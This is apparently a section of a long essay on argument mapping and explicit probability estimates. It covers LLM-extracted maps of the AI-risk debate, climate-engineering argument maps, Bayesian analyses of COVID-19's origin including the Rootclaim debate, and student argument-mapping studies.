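One reader might draw a chain in which advanced AI leads to unaligned drives, which lead to catastrophe. Another might draw self-preservation, the search for resources and a failure of alignment as three separate causes of catastrophe. Both maps are reasonable, but they can lead to different advice. Aligning the AI removes the danger in the first map but only one of three causes in the second, so some danger remains there unless the probability table makes a failure of alignment necessary for catastrophe.

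Johannes and Jelena Meyer, who have experience in formal logic and share the author's surname, tried the task by hand. They agreed on about 85 percent of the main causal links and 70 percent of the points. Their probabilities correlated at only about 0.6, so one person's numbers account for roughly a third of the variation in the other's. On some links they differed by 30 percentage points. One of their texts said that AI "may intensify cyber warfare", which a reader could fairly translate into any probability from 40 to 70 percent.

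Differences of that size compound over a long chain. If one reader assigns each of six steps a probability of 50 percent and another assigns each 80 percent, their estimates multiply to 1.6 percent and 26 percent. So a model that extracts the structure and leaves the probabilities blank may be more useful than one that fills them in.

This was a small test in one thesis, with two readers and very few texts, and the percentages are rough. The appendix also gives accuracy scores for the system, of around 0.75 to 0.80 out of 1 for structure. But these scores deserve little weight, because the main chapter says that thorough validation is still to come and describes what tests "would likely reveal". Another chapter, *Discussion*, says that the system misses connections an author leaves unstated. It recommends testing the system with hostile inputs, such as contradictory or circular arguments,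 and advises caution about using it without human review.

The variation can also be useful. According to the model's instructions, several extractions from one text should agree where the author was clear and differ where the author was ambiguous. The two readers each needed four to six hours for a paper that the system processed in under two minutes. At that speed, someone could make twenty maps of Carlsmith's report and examine the links that appear in only half of them.

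### Can the models judge the argument as well?

A language model could also help work out which arguments hold up. In Han and colleagues' tests on debates, graphs of arguments raised accuracy from 74 to 78 percent. But a different model, built to return a probability for each possible answer, got 77 percent without a graph. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from using that model's answer as the starting strength of the main claim. When they started the claim at a neutral 0.5 instead, accuracy fell to 75 percent.

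The graph helped most when the model had been unsure. When the model had been at least 80 percent confident, the graph corrected 25 mistakes but introduced 33. The formula also combined the scores more accurately than a language model, which was right 75 percent of the time when given the same graph and scores.

Han and colleagues also tried grounded extensions on conflicting web pages. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline said it had, but the article's text attributed the hole to the man's vomiting. A model that read the pages without the graph answered yes. In the graph, the more credible of two conflicting passages attacks the other, so the article's text defeated the headline, and the model using the graph answered no.

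Across one set of such questions, accuracy rose from 78.2 to 80.3 percent. On another set, using the method for every question lowered accuracy from 83 to 82 percent when the model had ten passages to read, and from 84.4 to 81 percent when it had five. In most cases no passage defeated any other, so the extension contained them all and gave the model no new information. An older method scored 62 percent on a set where a model that just read the pages scored 78 percent.

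These are modest gains on easier problems than AI risk. Nobody can look up whether alignment is hard, and a system that predicts which side wins a debate may be learning what persuades an audience. Scoring speakers' credibility would also be awkward. If the more credible speaker's claim always attacks the other's, giving LeCun a slightly higher score than Yampolskiy decides their dispute before anyone has looked at the arguments.

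### What is left for people to do

Automation largely solves the labour problem. No team of volunteers would have compared 9,182 pairs of arguments, and MTAIR might have lasted longer if a first draft of each module had taken minutes. Coverage also improves, but only within the chosen source, so an argument that no guest made to Lex Fridman isn't on the map, however important it is.

Updating the map is easier, since adding a new interview takes little effort. But Koçak and colleagues tuned their instructions to particular models, and say that anyone who switches models will have to repeat the tuning. Two runs on the same text can also produce slightly different structures. If next year's map differs from this year's, someone will have to check whether the difference comes from the debate or the software.

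An easy way to check the premises a model attributes to someone is to ask that person. Andreessen could probably read ten numbered premises in a minute and cross out the ones he doesn't hold. Koçak and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method doesn't need the speakers' participation, and neither they nor Meyer report showing people the maps of their own arguments.

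## What did maps of earlier scientific disputes achieve?

Most maps of the AI dispute are unfinished or only a few years old, so it's hard to tell from them what a finished map would be good for. People have mapped other disputes for longer, and in one case a government asked for the map.

### A map for a German ministry

Climate engineering means intervening in the climate on a large scale to offset human-caused warming, either by reflecting more sunlight into space or by removing carbon dioxide from the air. In 2010 the German Federal Ministry of Education and Research commissioned six studies of it. Gregor Betz, who later mapped Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Sebastian Cacean wrote the one on ethics. *Ethical Aspects of Climate Engineering* (Betz and Cacean, 2012) is an updated translation of that study, with arguments numbered up to 106.

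Two opposing theses are at the centre of the map: that research into a technology should start immediately, and that it must not take place. The main argument for research, slightly shortened, has five premises:

1. The technology should be ready for use at some point in the future.
2. Starting research now will probably make it ready in time.
3. There is no better alternative to starting now.
4. The side effects of the research are negligible compared with having the technology ready.
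5. If 1 to 4 are true, research should start now.

Premise 1 attracts the most objections. One is that there is no point in having the technology ready if using it would always be wrong.

"The technology" is a placeholder, because separate maps for each of about a dozen technologies would be very repetitive. Readers have to fill in a particular technology before judging an argument. For example, one objection is that stopping the intervention abruptly would cause rapid and catastrophic climate change. This is a serious worry about reflecting sunlight, but perhaps not about machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air. A map of the AI dispute could use "AI" as a placeholder in the same way, since the term can mean a chatbot or a superintelligence and many arguments work for only one of them.

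Betz and Cacean sketched most of the arguments in a sentence or two and wrote out only a few as premises and conclusions. Writing those few out showed how strong an objection would have to be. Supporters of research say that in a climate emergency a risky technology could be the lesser evil, so it should be ready. Their first premise is only that people *may* one day face a situation in which the worst possible result of using the technology is less bad than the worst possible result of not using it. To deny this, an opponent has to claim that, whatever researchers learn, it will certainly remain possible for the technology to make even the most catastrophic outcomes worse. That is a much stronger claim than that the technology might make things worse.

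Opponents base their own argument on this stronger claim. Both sides' arguments use the principle that if nobody can estimate the probabilities and the worst outcomes are catastrophic, one should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. So the two sides can agree about how cautious to be, but they disagree about whether research could rule out the worst case. This is easy to miss when one side sounds more cautious than the other.

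### Checking whether a position is coherent

The book's last chapter, *Coherent Positions and their Logico-argumentative Implications*, uses the map to test four invented positions. Here, accepting an argument means accepting all its premises and its conclusion, and rejecting it means holding that at least one premise is false. A coherent person accepts whatever follows from the claims they accept and rejects direct objections to those claims.

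In the first position, someone wants to develop a way of brightening clouds over the ocean immediately, because it would be cheaper and easier than cutting emissions. This commits the person to quite a lot:

- Since research should start now, they have to reject the ban on research and every direct argument for it.
- Since the technology should be ready for use, they have to deny that using it would be wrong, and reject every argument that it would be.
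- Since it is cheaper, they have to reject three objections about cost and benefit. These are that brighter clouds would leave some of the damage untouched, such as the growing acidity of the oceans, that the indirect costs would be high, and that giving people a technology doesn't make up for harming them.
- Since it is better than cutting emissions, they have to reject the thesis that cutting emissions should come first, along with five arguments for that thesis. One of the five is that whoever caused a problem should solve it.
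- They also have to reject any argument that assumes this thesis.

Because of the last item, this supporter of research has to give up one of the arguments for it, that research will reveal the technology's limits and so encourage people to cut emissions. That argument assumes the thesis. So does the well-known objection that research will weaken efforts to cut emissions, but that objection needn't bother someone who thinks brightening clouds is a better way to deal with warming. In all, the position requires rejecting at least 16 of the numbered arguments, and it leaves the person free to accept or reject the lesser-evil argument.

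In the second position, someone wants research into fertilizing the ocean with iron, but only to expose the risks. This person thinks using the technology would be wrong and cutting emissions comes first, so they must reject the lesser-evil argument. People holding either position would vote for research but agree about little else.

The test is easy to pass, though, because a person can reject an argument by saying which premise is false without saying why. Someone could deny one premise in each of the 16 arguments, give no reasons, and still be coherent. The test catches contradictions and forgotten objections, but it can't distinguish a carefully reasoned position from one held stubbornly. There are always several coherent positions, and the chapter acknowledges that argument maps "do not mark out one single position as being particularly plausible or well-founded".

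It would still be useful in the AI dispute. Someone who trusts engineers to fix misaligned AI during a long middle period has to reject the claims that AI will improve too fast for that and that AIs will hide their faults until it is too late. But that person can stay undecided about the orthogonality thesis and about whether a superintelligence could defeat humanity.

### What the map did for the assessment

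The mapmakers had intended to stay neutral. According to the book's *Introduction*, elected decision-makers should choose a policy's goals, so an ethical adviser should offer only conditional advice, such as "if you accept these values and this forecast, then this objection fails". The number of arguments for a thesis also doesn't count as evidence that it is true.

But mapmakers can't avoid making choices about the content. Hardly anyone in the debate had explicitly stated the main argument for research. Betz and Cacean inferred it from what people were arguing about, which they say is why they give no references for it. They also added four arguments about justice, based on theories such as John Rawls's, that nobody had yet applied to climate engineering. The book labels these additions, and they probably improve the map, but they mean it isn't purely a record of what people had said.

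Betz (2013), in *Mapping the climate engineering controversy*, describes three uses of the map in the German assessment. The map gave the ethics report its structure, with a chapter for each part of the debate. It let the authors work out for the ministry what each possible position would commit it to. It also helped to combine the six studies into one final report, in which the chapters on physics, society and governance state which arguments on the map their findings affect. The last use seems the most valuable, because a reader could trace a technical finding back to the question it helped to answer, whereas Carlsmith's list of premises has no place for evidence.

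This is a mapmaker's own account, and it includes no example of a decision the ministry made differently because of the map. Betz points out that a map's influence depends on whether people read the report, and suggests talks, videos or an interactive website to reach more people.

The map also started going out of date immediately. A poster version, *The Moral Controversy about Climate Engineering*, came out in February 2011, marked as preliminary and incomplete, with a request for missing arguments. Betz and Cacean released a newer version a year later. Their book followed in May 2012 but still described roughly the debate of spring 2011. A search had found 44 new articles on "geoengineering" in 2011, and they called for continuous updates. The AI dispute produces far more than 44 articles a year, many of them about systems that didn't exist the year before.

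### What a computer found missing

*Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2020) translated part of this map into formulas that a computer could check. It used Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking proofs in higher-order logic, where statements can be about properties and relations as well as things. Higher-order logic can also represent other logics, such as one with a symbol for "possibly", so arguments that need different logics can go into the same file.

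They chose eight arguments, seven of them from a group of 15 about risk. Four are single claims. They wrote out the other four as premises and a conclusion, adding whatever the original left unstated, and had a program prove that each conclusion followed from its premises. To test an arrow between arguments, they had another program search for a countermodel. For an arrow of support, this is an imaginary situation where the supporting claim is true and the claim it supports is false, and for an arrow of attack, it is one where both claims are true. If the program found a countermodel, they looked for a premise to add and then proved that the arrow held.

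The stated premise of the objection about stopping abruptly is that a catastrophe will follow if people stop the intervention abruptly. The conclusion that a catastrophe is possible also requires the premise that an abrupt stop is possible, which is easy to grant. The map also has an arrow from this objection to the claim that using climate engineering is morally wrong, but the computer found a countermodel to that step. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add the premise that if climate engineering could be catastrophic, using it is wrong.

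This premise is very strong, and a supporter of the lesser-evil argument would deny it. Using a technology that might be catastrophic could be the right choice if doing nothing could be even worse. Anyone who argues from "AI could cause a catastrophe" to "nobody should build it" needs a similar premise and should expect a similar reply.

They checked seven links between arguments in this way, four of support and three of attack. The computer found a countermodel to every one, and three added premises were enough to repair all seven:

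- If climate engineering could be catastrophic, using it is wrong.
- If every act of climate engineering is wrong, using climate engineering is wrong.
- Cutting emissions is not wrong.

The second is close to a truism. The third supports the reply that cutting emissions is also partly irreversible and has unforeseen side effects. Without it, a critic could accept that all irreversible interventions are wrong and conclude that cutting emissions is wrong too.

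One gap was in the argument's logic. Its premises were that institutions may be unable to control a risky technology for decades, and that if they can't, a catastrophe is possible. These premises show only that a catastrophe is possibly possible. To conclude that it is possible, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to adopt a rule that whatever is possibly possible is possible. Most people would accept this rule without noticing that the argument depends on it.

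Formalizing the arguments also led them to redraw some arrows. On the original map, "irreversible interventions unacceptably narrow the options of future generations" supports "climate engineering is irreversible". That seems mistaken, because the first claim is no reason to believe the second. On the new map, the two claims jointly support the conclusion that climate engineering is wrong. The reply about cutting emissions is consistent with climate engineering being irreversible, so it now attacks the claim that irreversible interventions are wrong.

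The computer could not check whether the formulas matched the meaning of the original arguments. In Betz and Cacean's version of one argument, using a "risk technology" is wrong as long as nobody can reliably predict its side effects. They doubt that the reply about cutting emissions damages this argument, presumably because cutting emissions isn't a risk technology. In Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's version, *any* intervention with unpredictable side effects is wrong, and the same reply succeeds. Both versions are reasonable readings of a one-sentence argument, and a proof that the reply succeeds against one of them doesn't settle which is better.

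People still had to do the most difficult work. The two researchers translated the sentences and came up with the missing premises by hand, and they took the arguments from an existing map. They also covered only eight arguments from a map whose numbering runs to 106. But the exercise suggests that arrows on an informal map deserve some suspicion, because seven out of seven needed an extra premise on a map made by people who specialize in analysing arguments.

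### Eight hundred arguments about thinking machines

Robert Horn's printed maps are much larger. They cover the debate that Alan Turing began in 1950 by predicting that, by the end of the century, people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Yoshimi (2004), in *Mapping the Structure of Debate*, describes working on the maps from 1992 to 1997. The team read more than 400 articles and books and extracted 801 arguments by over 380 authors. They sorted these into 77 regions, on questions such as whether computers can be creative and whether they can have free will. In 1997 Russell McBride, another team member, reported six charts with almost 600 claims, but by publication there were seven charts, each three feet by four.

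Horn (1998), in *Using Argumentation Analysis To Examine History And Status Of A Major Debate*, explains how the team chose which arguments to include. Each had to come from an established publication, which ruled out emails, newsgroups and online forums. If several people had made the same argument, the team used the earliest or best-known version. They left out most arguments that were tentative, repetitive or extremely technical, but kept a few outrageous ones for fun.

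These rules make a map manageable but would exclude much of the AI dispute. Bensinger's five premises, Froolow's simulation and Müller and Cannon's exchange with their critics all appeared on forums. Many participants also hedge their claims, and Horn excluded tentative arguments, reasoning that mapmakers rarely draw a mountain that "may exist".

Horn made the maps mainly for students and scholars, and at least some were grateful. One graduate student said the maps would have saved 500 hours in the first year of graduate school. Saygin (2001), in *Review of Horn, R. et.al. Mapping Great Debates*, explains that a map might help so much because articles on AI are spread over several disciplines and can be hard to find. But scholars who saw the maps often asked, "So, what's the answer?", and many students were frustrated that Horn had decided not to judge the arguments.

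Horn defined disagreement loosely. Yoshimi later proposed a stricter definition, under which one argument disputes another if its conclusion denies a claim in the other, it is relevant to the other, and its author meant it as a reply. The test for relevance is to turn the first claim into a question and check whether the reply answers it. For example, the claim that computers that pass Turing's test can think becomes "Can computers that pass Turing's test think?" The reply that computers can't think because they aren't creative is about the same subject but doesn't address that question.

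Most chains of replies had fewer than five or six arguments, because after a few rounds people began to discuss something else, which the team called "thread drift". Debates grew instead as people raised separate objections to the same claim, and a single controversial claim could attract 10 or 20 of them.

In the small attack graph of the AI dispute, the verdict on the catastrophe case kept changing as the chain of replies grew. If real chains end because people change the subject, the last argument may be undefeated only because nobody answered it, and Dung's rules would still accept it.

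The paper format also caused problems. To fit everything onto seven charts, the team squeezed the chains together, and Yoshimi says this largely hid the structure of the debate, though showing that structure had been one of the main reasons for drawing the charts. The team also let each argument dispute only one other, because more arrows would have made the charts unreadable. If an argument had several targets, they could write a slightly different version for each. Cottier and Shah had a similar problem with clutter in their diagram of AI alignment.

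The charts end with the 1990s, so they don't cover language models. In 2007 the makers of Debategraph put the maps online, where anyone could extend them, though updates depended on volunteers. Their announcement, *Can computers think?*, calls the charts a masterpiece but notes that they took a small team many years and that the debate had continued to change.

The first reader to comment, a self-described hardline follower of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, thought that almost every box on the map was confused. The reply was that readers could correct the map, whether the confusion came from the mapmakers or from the debate. Being able to correct the map doesn't help someone who thinks the whole question is a mistake and would rather delete boxes than add them. People who call talk of AI extinction a distraction are in much the same position.

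### A thousand arguments for Copenhagen

A more ambitious online map was meant for people about to negotiate a climate treaty. The ESSENCE project, which brought together groups from the Open University, MIT and elsewhere, began in January 2009 and planned to map the issues facing the United Nations climate conference in Copenhagen that December. The Open University's *ESSENCE* announced the project as the first global "climate collective intelligence event". *Argumentation Map Generation with Conceptual Graphs* (De Moor, Park and Croitoru, 2009) lists resolving conflict and restoring trust among the project's aims.

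The British newspaper The Independent put the Debategraph version on its website and invited readers to contribute. ParticipateDB's *Copenhagen Summit Map* records that during the conference, Chris Tomich, a consultant in Perth, organized volunteers to map the proceedings from webcasts and other material. The Independent's *Debategraph* reports that the climate maps held more than a thousand arguments by then. Anyone could add to the maps or rate their contents.

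The maps contained a thousand arguments, more than Horn's team collected in five years, but the organizers' announcements don't give the number of participants or show whether any negotiator looked at the maps. The announcements also date from before or during the conference, so they describe hopes more than results. The conference ended without a binding treaty. That can hardly be blamed on the maps, but there is also no sign that they resolved a conflict.

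Part of the difficulty may have been the audience. De Moor and colleagues point out that a map's users are often not its makers, and that it is very easy to get lost as a map grows. A minister drafting a law on emissions doesn't want a thousand arguments. They proposed a service that would pick out, for instance, every position that a business supports and an environmental group opposes, or the reverse. This would be useful in a map of the AI dispute too, but somebody would have to record who holds each view.

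People can enjoy such a tool even if it has little influence. *Citizens’ Evaluation of an Online Argument Visualisation Platform for eParticipation* reports that most users of another online map, about the environment and climate change, found it interesting and understandable and said they would use it again, though some had complaints.

### Oil platforms off California

The MTAIR team's favourite example is a decision model about what to do with the huge oil platforms off Santa Barbara when the oil ran out. Environmental groups, oil companies, marine biologists, fishermen, shipping interests and several government agencies had disagreed about this for decades. According to the MTAIR team, using the model led them to discuss specific assumptions, objectives and options, and 20 of 22 organizations then agreed on the same plan. California's legislature passed the plan into law almost unanimously.

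If the model did this, it had far more influence than any of the argument maps. The team say they saw the project at first hand, but their account is not independent. It appears in an article that recommends Analytica, the commercial program in which they built their own model of AI risk, and one of the authors, Lonnie Chrisman, is an executive at Lumina, which makes Analytica. The agreement may also have had other causes, such as the money that a cheaper way of dealing with the platforms would save.

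Even on the most favourable reading, the platforms were an easier case than AI. The organizations had a definite decision to make, with a limited number of options. They didn't have to settle a question about the past, as people who argue about the origin of COVID-19 do. They could also support the same plan for different reasons. For example, a fisherman and an oil executive can agree to leave part of a platform in the sea even if they disagree about how the sea should be used.

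When a full exchange of arguments doesn't settle a dispute, the book on climate engineering similarly recommends looking for policies that are compatible with many different positions. Someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 2 percent and someone who puts it at 40 percent might both want outsiders to test powerful models before companies release them, though they probably wouldn't both want a ban.

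## Why did Bayesian analyses of the origin of COVID-19 disagree?

Where COVID-19 came from is a question of fact, so people who disagree about it can't look for a plan that suits them all, as people who disagree about oil platforms can. One hypothesis is that the virus passed to humans from an animal, most likely at a market in the Chinese city of Wuhan. The other is that it leaked from a laboratory there. Several people have calculated the odds from much the same evidence, so comparing their results shows how well explicit numbers work in a factual dispute.

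### Multiplying the evidence

When there are many pieces of evidence, Bayesian reasoning is easiest with odds:

final odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio 1 × likelihood ratio 2 × …

The prior odds are the odds someone gives a hypothesis before considering the evidence. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Suppose you start with even odds between an animal origin and a lab origin. The first known patients worked at a market that sold wild animals, and you think this is 100 times more likely if the virus came from an animal. The virus also has a feature that you think is 20 times more likely if it came from a lab. Multiplying the prior odds by the two likelihood ratios gives 1 × 100 × 1/20, or odds of 5 to 1 in favor of an animal origin, which is a probability of 83 percent.

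*What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025), a discussion on a statistics blog, includes one contributor's point that evolution produces improbable things anyway. That is true, but a piece of evidence can be very improbable under both hypotheses and still favour one, because only the ratio of the two probabilities matters.

Multiplication also compounds mistakes. Suppose ten pieces of evidence favour neither side, but somebody gives each a ratio of 2 in favour of a leak. The product is 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, which is an unwarranted 99.9 percent confidence in a leak. If the ten errors went in random directions, they would partly cancel, and the result would typically be wrong by a factor of about nine. But one person usually chooses all ten ratios, and someone who already suspects a leak will probably err in that direction each time.

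### The $100,000 debate

The Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf started Rootclaim to apply this method to public controversies. In *Inside the Calculation*, Rootclaim promises "mathematically indisputable conclusions" from small questions that people can answer. Its *What is the source of COVID-19 (SARS-CoV-2)?* (2020) gave an 89 percent probability that researchers had developed the virus in gain-of-function work (experiments that give a virus new abilities) and accidentally released it. Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of Rootclaim's conclusions.

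Peter Miller, a programmer and mountaineer who had never debated before, took the bet, although $100,000 was a large part of his wealth. The two sides agreed on two judges. Will van Treuren was a pharmaceutical entrepreneur trained in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer was an applied mathematician who had worked on virology. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The three sessions covered the early cases, the genetics of the virus, and how to combine the evidence. In each, both sides presented their arguments and then took questions for three hours. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the contest on Astral Codex Ten in 2024.

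Miller's main evidence was the Huanan market, where the first five confirmed patients were vendors. About one in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked there, so he put the chance that a leak would first show up among them at one in 10,000. Wilf replied that a crowded, badly ventilated market with cold, wet surfaces is a natural place for an outbreak to be noticed, wherever it began.

Rootclaim's side relied on the fact that Wuhan has a major coronavirus laboratory and on the virus's furin cleavage site, a short stretch of its spike protein that helps it infect human airways. None of the virus's known close relatives has such a site. In 2018, the laboratory and American colleagues applied for a grant to add these sites to bat viruses. Miller answered that the application failed, that the Americans were supposed to add the sites, and that nobody has shown that the laboratory had a virus close enough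 to SARS-CoV-2 to start from.

Both judges decided for Miller, and each also published a calculation but had little faith in it. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words of reasoning before adding a calculation, and doubted that it was an appropriate way to estimate the answer. Van Treuren thought that Bayesian methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because they still rely on intuitive judgments but make them harder to see.

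### Where the estimates part

Alexander put the calculations into one table, along with his own and one by Daniel Filan, who had also watched the debate. The version below groups his 23 items of evidence. Each number multiplies the odds of a leak, so a number below 1 favours a natural origin.

| | Wilf | Alexander | Filan | Van Treuren | Stansifer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds, if the lab was working on the virus | 80 | 16 | 5 | 165 | 128 |
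| Whether the lab had, and could make, such a virus | 1/5 | 1/6 | 1/25 | 1/2,000 | 1/330 |
| First known cases at the market | 1/2 | 1/500 | 1/330 | 1/1,000 | 1/2,000 |
| Other evidence from the market and early strains | 4 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Features of the virus | 50 | 25 | 24 | 4.3 | 40 |
| Everything else | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.3 | 10 | 1/10 |
| Final odds of a leak | 530 to 1 for | 17 to 1 against | 25 to 1 against | 285 to 1 against | 1,300 to 1 against |

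Miller isn't in the table because his numbers, which made a leak less likely than one in 10²⁰, were a parody. Alexander at first presented them as partly serious, and he apologised for this in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*. The estimates span 23 orders of magnitude if Miller's is included, and differ by a factor of about 700,000 if it isn't. Those from the four people who weren't contestants differ by a factor of nearly 80, about enough to turn 90 percent confidence in one hypothesis into 90 percent confidence in the other. These estimates could draw on patient records and genomes. Carlsmith's reviewers had nothing comparable, and the odds implied by their overall estimates differ by a factor of about 17 million.

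The first row gives everyone's prior on the assumption that the laboratory was working on the virus. All of them favour a leak, the two judges' most strongly. The second row includes the chance that the laboratory wasn't working on it, which leaves Wilf's odds at 16 to 1 for a leak and van Treuren's at 12 to 1 against. Van Treuren was sure that the laboratory had unpublished viruses, as most such laboratories do, but gave only a 1 percent chance that one of them was close enough to SARS-CoV-2.

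The analyses disagree most about the market. If we put Wilf's 1/2 into the other columns and change nothing else, Alexander's result becomes 15 to 1 in favour of a leak, Filan's about 7 to 1 and van Treuren's nearly 2 to 1, while Stansifer's is close to even. If we put Alexander's 1/500 into Wilf's column, Wilf's 530 to 1 falls to about 2 to 1.

The debate devoted a whole session to the features of the virus. All five analyses find that these features favour a leak, and four of the five estimates are within a factor of about two of one another.

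### Counting one surprise twice

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis. Miller said that the furin cleavage site has two odd features, and that an engineer would have a 1 in 10 chance of choosing the first and a 1 in 20 chance of choosing the second. Multiplying these gives 1 in 200. But researchers who make one strange choice may be deliberately testing strange designs. If the second choice has a 1 in 2 chance given the first, the combined chance is 1 in 20, and the evidence against a leak is ten times weaker.

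The same problem affects evidence for a leak. Van Treuren gave a factor of 25 to the inserted genetic code that created the site and another factor of 10 to the unusual way it encodes one of its amino acids, for a combined factor of 250. Miller pointed out that this encoding is common in animals, and that viruses sometimes pick up pieces of their host's genetic code. If that happened here, the encoding is unsurprising given the insertion, and the combined factor should be nearer 25.

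Miller has also said he may have counted the secrecy a leak would require too many times. He and Alexander argued about whether the prior involved double counting too.

A factor of ten matters in Alexander's analysis, even though it is small next to 23 orders of magnitude. He gave a factor of ten or more to only three of the 23 items, and his final odds were 17 to 1. One such decision about dependence could lower those odds to less than 2 to 1 or raise them to 170 to 1. A Bayesian network could show the links by making "the researchers were testing strange designs" a common parent of both odd features, but somebody would still have to guess how strong the links are.

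### Rootclaim's reply

Wilf did not change his mind, and complained in *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024) that his caution had counted against him. He had kept all his ratios moderate to allow for mistakes nobody had thought of. For example, he says he could have argued that the furin cleavage site had a one-in-a-million chance of evolving naturally, but he used 1 in 20. Miller made no such allowance. Wilf thinks that when the judges couldn't tell who was right, they settled on something like an average, which the extreme numbers dominated.

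The allowance is reasonable in principle. A DNA test might match only one innocent person in a billion, but laboratories mix up samples far more often than that, so a match doesn't make the odds of guilt a billion to one. But it's hard to know how large the allowance should be. Alexander points out that allowing 1 percent for each of 100 far-fetched reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow would make sunrise unlikely, much as a 99 percent chance of surviving each year made long-term survival unlikely in Harms's parody. During the debate, Wilf said the evidence would imply odds of 700 million to one for a leak without any allowance for human error. His adjusted odds were about 530 to 1, so the allowance changed the odds by a factor of more than a million, far more than any piece of evidence in his column did.

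Wilf also argued that the judges had misjudged the market evidence. Miller's one in 10,000 is the probability of the market cluster if there was a leak, and a likelihood ratio must compare it with the probability of the same cluster if the origin was natural. Wilf put that second probability below 3 percent, since an animal virus could also have reached people through restaurants, farms or other markets. That alone reduces the evidence for a natural origin from a factor of 10,000 to about 300. He then argued that one in 10,000 is far too low. When China had almost no COVID-19, several new outbreaks first appeared at seafood markets, so a leak should have at least a 1 percent chance of first becoming visible at a large seafood market, which lowers the factor to about 3. Wilf (2024), in *COVID origins debate*, accused Alexander of relying on rules of thumb instead of working through this analysis.

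Alexander replied that investigators had traced most of those later outbreaks to imported frozen fish or migrant workers, neither of which could have brought the virus to Wuhan before it existed elsewhere. He also quoted articles from 2004 and 2006 that named such markets as a likely source of new epidemics, so 3 percent seemed too low.

He had weaker grounds for his own figure of 1/500. He started with one in 10,000, multiplied it by four because the market had perhaps a quarter of Wuhan's opportunities for an animal virus to spread, and then by five, partly because Wilf disagreed so strongly. An early version of his calculation contained errors and put the probability of a natural origin at 99.999 percent. He had planned to ignore that result and go on believing the probability was about 90 percent.

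Wilf and Alexander could see from the table which number to argue about, and they argued about it at length, but afterwards Alexander still couldn't work out why Wilf was so sure.

### Later calculations

More recent analyses have not converged. In *An Inconvenient Probability v5.10*, the physicist Michael Weissman (2024) made a long Bayesian case for a leak. In *Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, he also went through Alexander's table line by line and objected that its 17 to 1 odds against a leak depend entirely on two items about the market, which have a combined factor of 5,000. Without them, the same table gives odds of about 300 to 1 for a leak.

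Weissman's result is also sensitive to the wide range of prior odds he allowed, some of which overwhelmingly favour a natural origin. In an exchange with Weissman, a reader calculated that excluding prior odds above 100,000:1 in favour of a natural origin would raise the final odds of a leak from 300:1 to 1,000:1.

In *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, the economist Andrew Levin multiplied four ratios, 2.3, 20, 27 and 12, to get odds of 14,900 to 1 for a leak. The last two come from the pattern of early cases with no known link to the market and the pattern of cases among its vendors. Levin counts the details of the vendors' cases as evidence for a leak, while Alexander considers the fact that the first patients were vendors the best evidence against one. Levin reports that the conclusion holds when the statistical analysis is changed. But if a flaw in how officials searched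 for patients shaped both patterns, multiplying 27 by 12 counts that flaw twice. According to The Money Illusion's *Three Bayesian estimates*, Levin had earlier presented odds of 100 million to 1.

Because the items are written down, readers can check how a later correction affects the estimates in Alexander's comparison. In 2022 Jonathan Pekar and 28 co-authors calculated that the virus probably entered humans twice, which would be hard to explain by a leak. Econ Journal Watch describes a fundamental error in that calculation, which Angus McCowan noticed first. When Weissman corrected it using the original data and simulations, a single entry became more likely. Only Miller had given the double entry its own weight, a factor of 4, so the other five totals do not change.

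*Controversy over different estimates of covid origins probabilities* (2025) describes a World Health Organization report from that year as the latest statement of a scientific consensus that an animal origin is most likely, though a lab leak remains possible. It adds that the report probably won't change any minds. Members of the WHO's advisory group published their final statement in February 2026, and later that month Janik (2026) posted a Bayesian analysis disputing it, *The Math Doesn’t Lie*.

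Alexander suggested that Rootclaim test its method by training five people in it, having them analyse the same hard question separately, and seeing whether their answers agreed. This test would not require settling the origin of the virus first. Wilf doubted that it would convince many people, but said Rootclaim had no better ideas.

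## Does laying out the argument change what people believe?

Explicit numbers didn't lead Wilf and Alexander to agree, but that is only two people, and one of them had $100,000 at stake. Broader evidence comes from students who learned to map arguments and from forecasters who spent two months arguing about AI.

### What students learn from drawing maps

In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) tested 105 first-year Princeton students who took a 12-week seminar between 2013 and 2017. Each week the students read passages by philosophers such as Judith Jarvis Thomson and David Lewis and used a program to map the arguments, placing reasons and objections below the claim they concerned and giving implicit premises dashed borders. The instructors seldom explained the readings but wrote detailed comments on every student's maps. The comparison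 group was 56 other first-year students, mostly recruited from those who had wanted to take the seminar when it was full.

Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test at the start and end of the semester. The seminar students got 2.6 more questions right the second time, and the comparison group got 0.5 more. The difference is 0.71 standard deviations, which is large for a single course. The seminar students had started slightly lower and so had more room to improve. After allowing for that, their advantage was 1.5 questions. A grader who didn't know who had written which essay also scored the seminar students' essays 0.87 standard deviations higher than those of students in a lecture course who had the same readings and topics.

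The diagrams may not explain all of the improvement. The seminar students were supposed to spend at least ten hours a week analysing arguments, while the comparison group had no special training. Cullen and colleagues say their design can't separate the effect of the maps from that of intensive teaching. Earlier studies of argument mapping that used the same test found only slight improvements. A review by Ricco (2025), *Argumentative Reasoning*, links skill in arguing, however people acquire it, to deeper learning and better writing.

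These studies measured how well students understood and used arguments, not whether they agreed with them. A student could map Thomson's defence of abortion perfectly and still think abortion is wrong. But the skill would be useful in the AI dispute. A common mistake among the students was to draw premises that support a conclusion only when combined as if they were independent reasons, which makes the conclusion look better supported than it is.

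People can also understand a map and reject its conclusion. *Knowledge-driven enhancements for task composition in bioinformatics* describes a small test of a program that presented arguments about biological data. The biologists rated their understanding of the arguments at 7 out of 9, compared with 3 for the other users, but more than half of the biologists overrode the program's results with their own knowledge. They had some reason to, because the experimenters had arbitrarily changed how much weight the program gave its sources.

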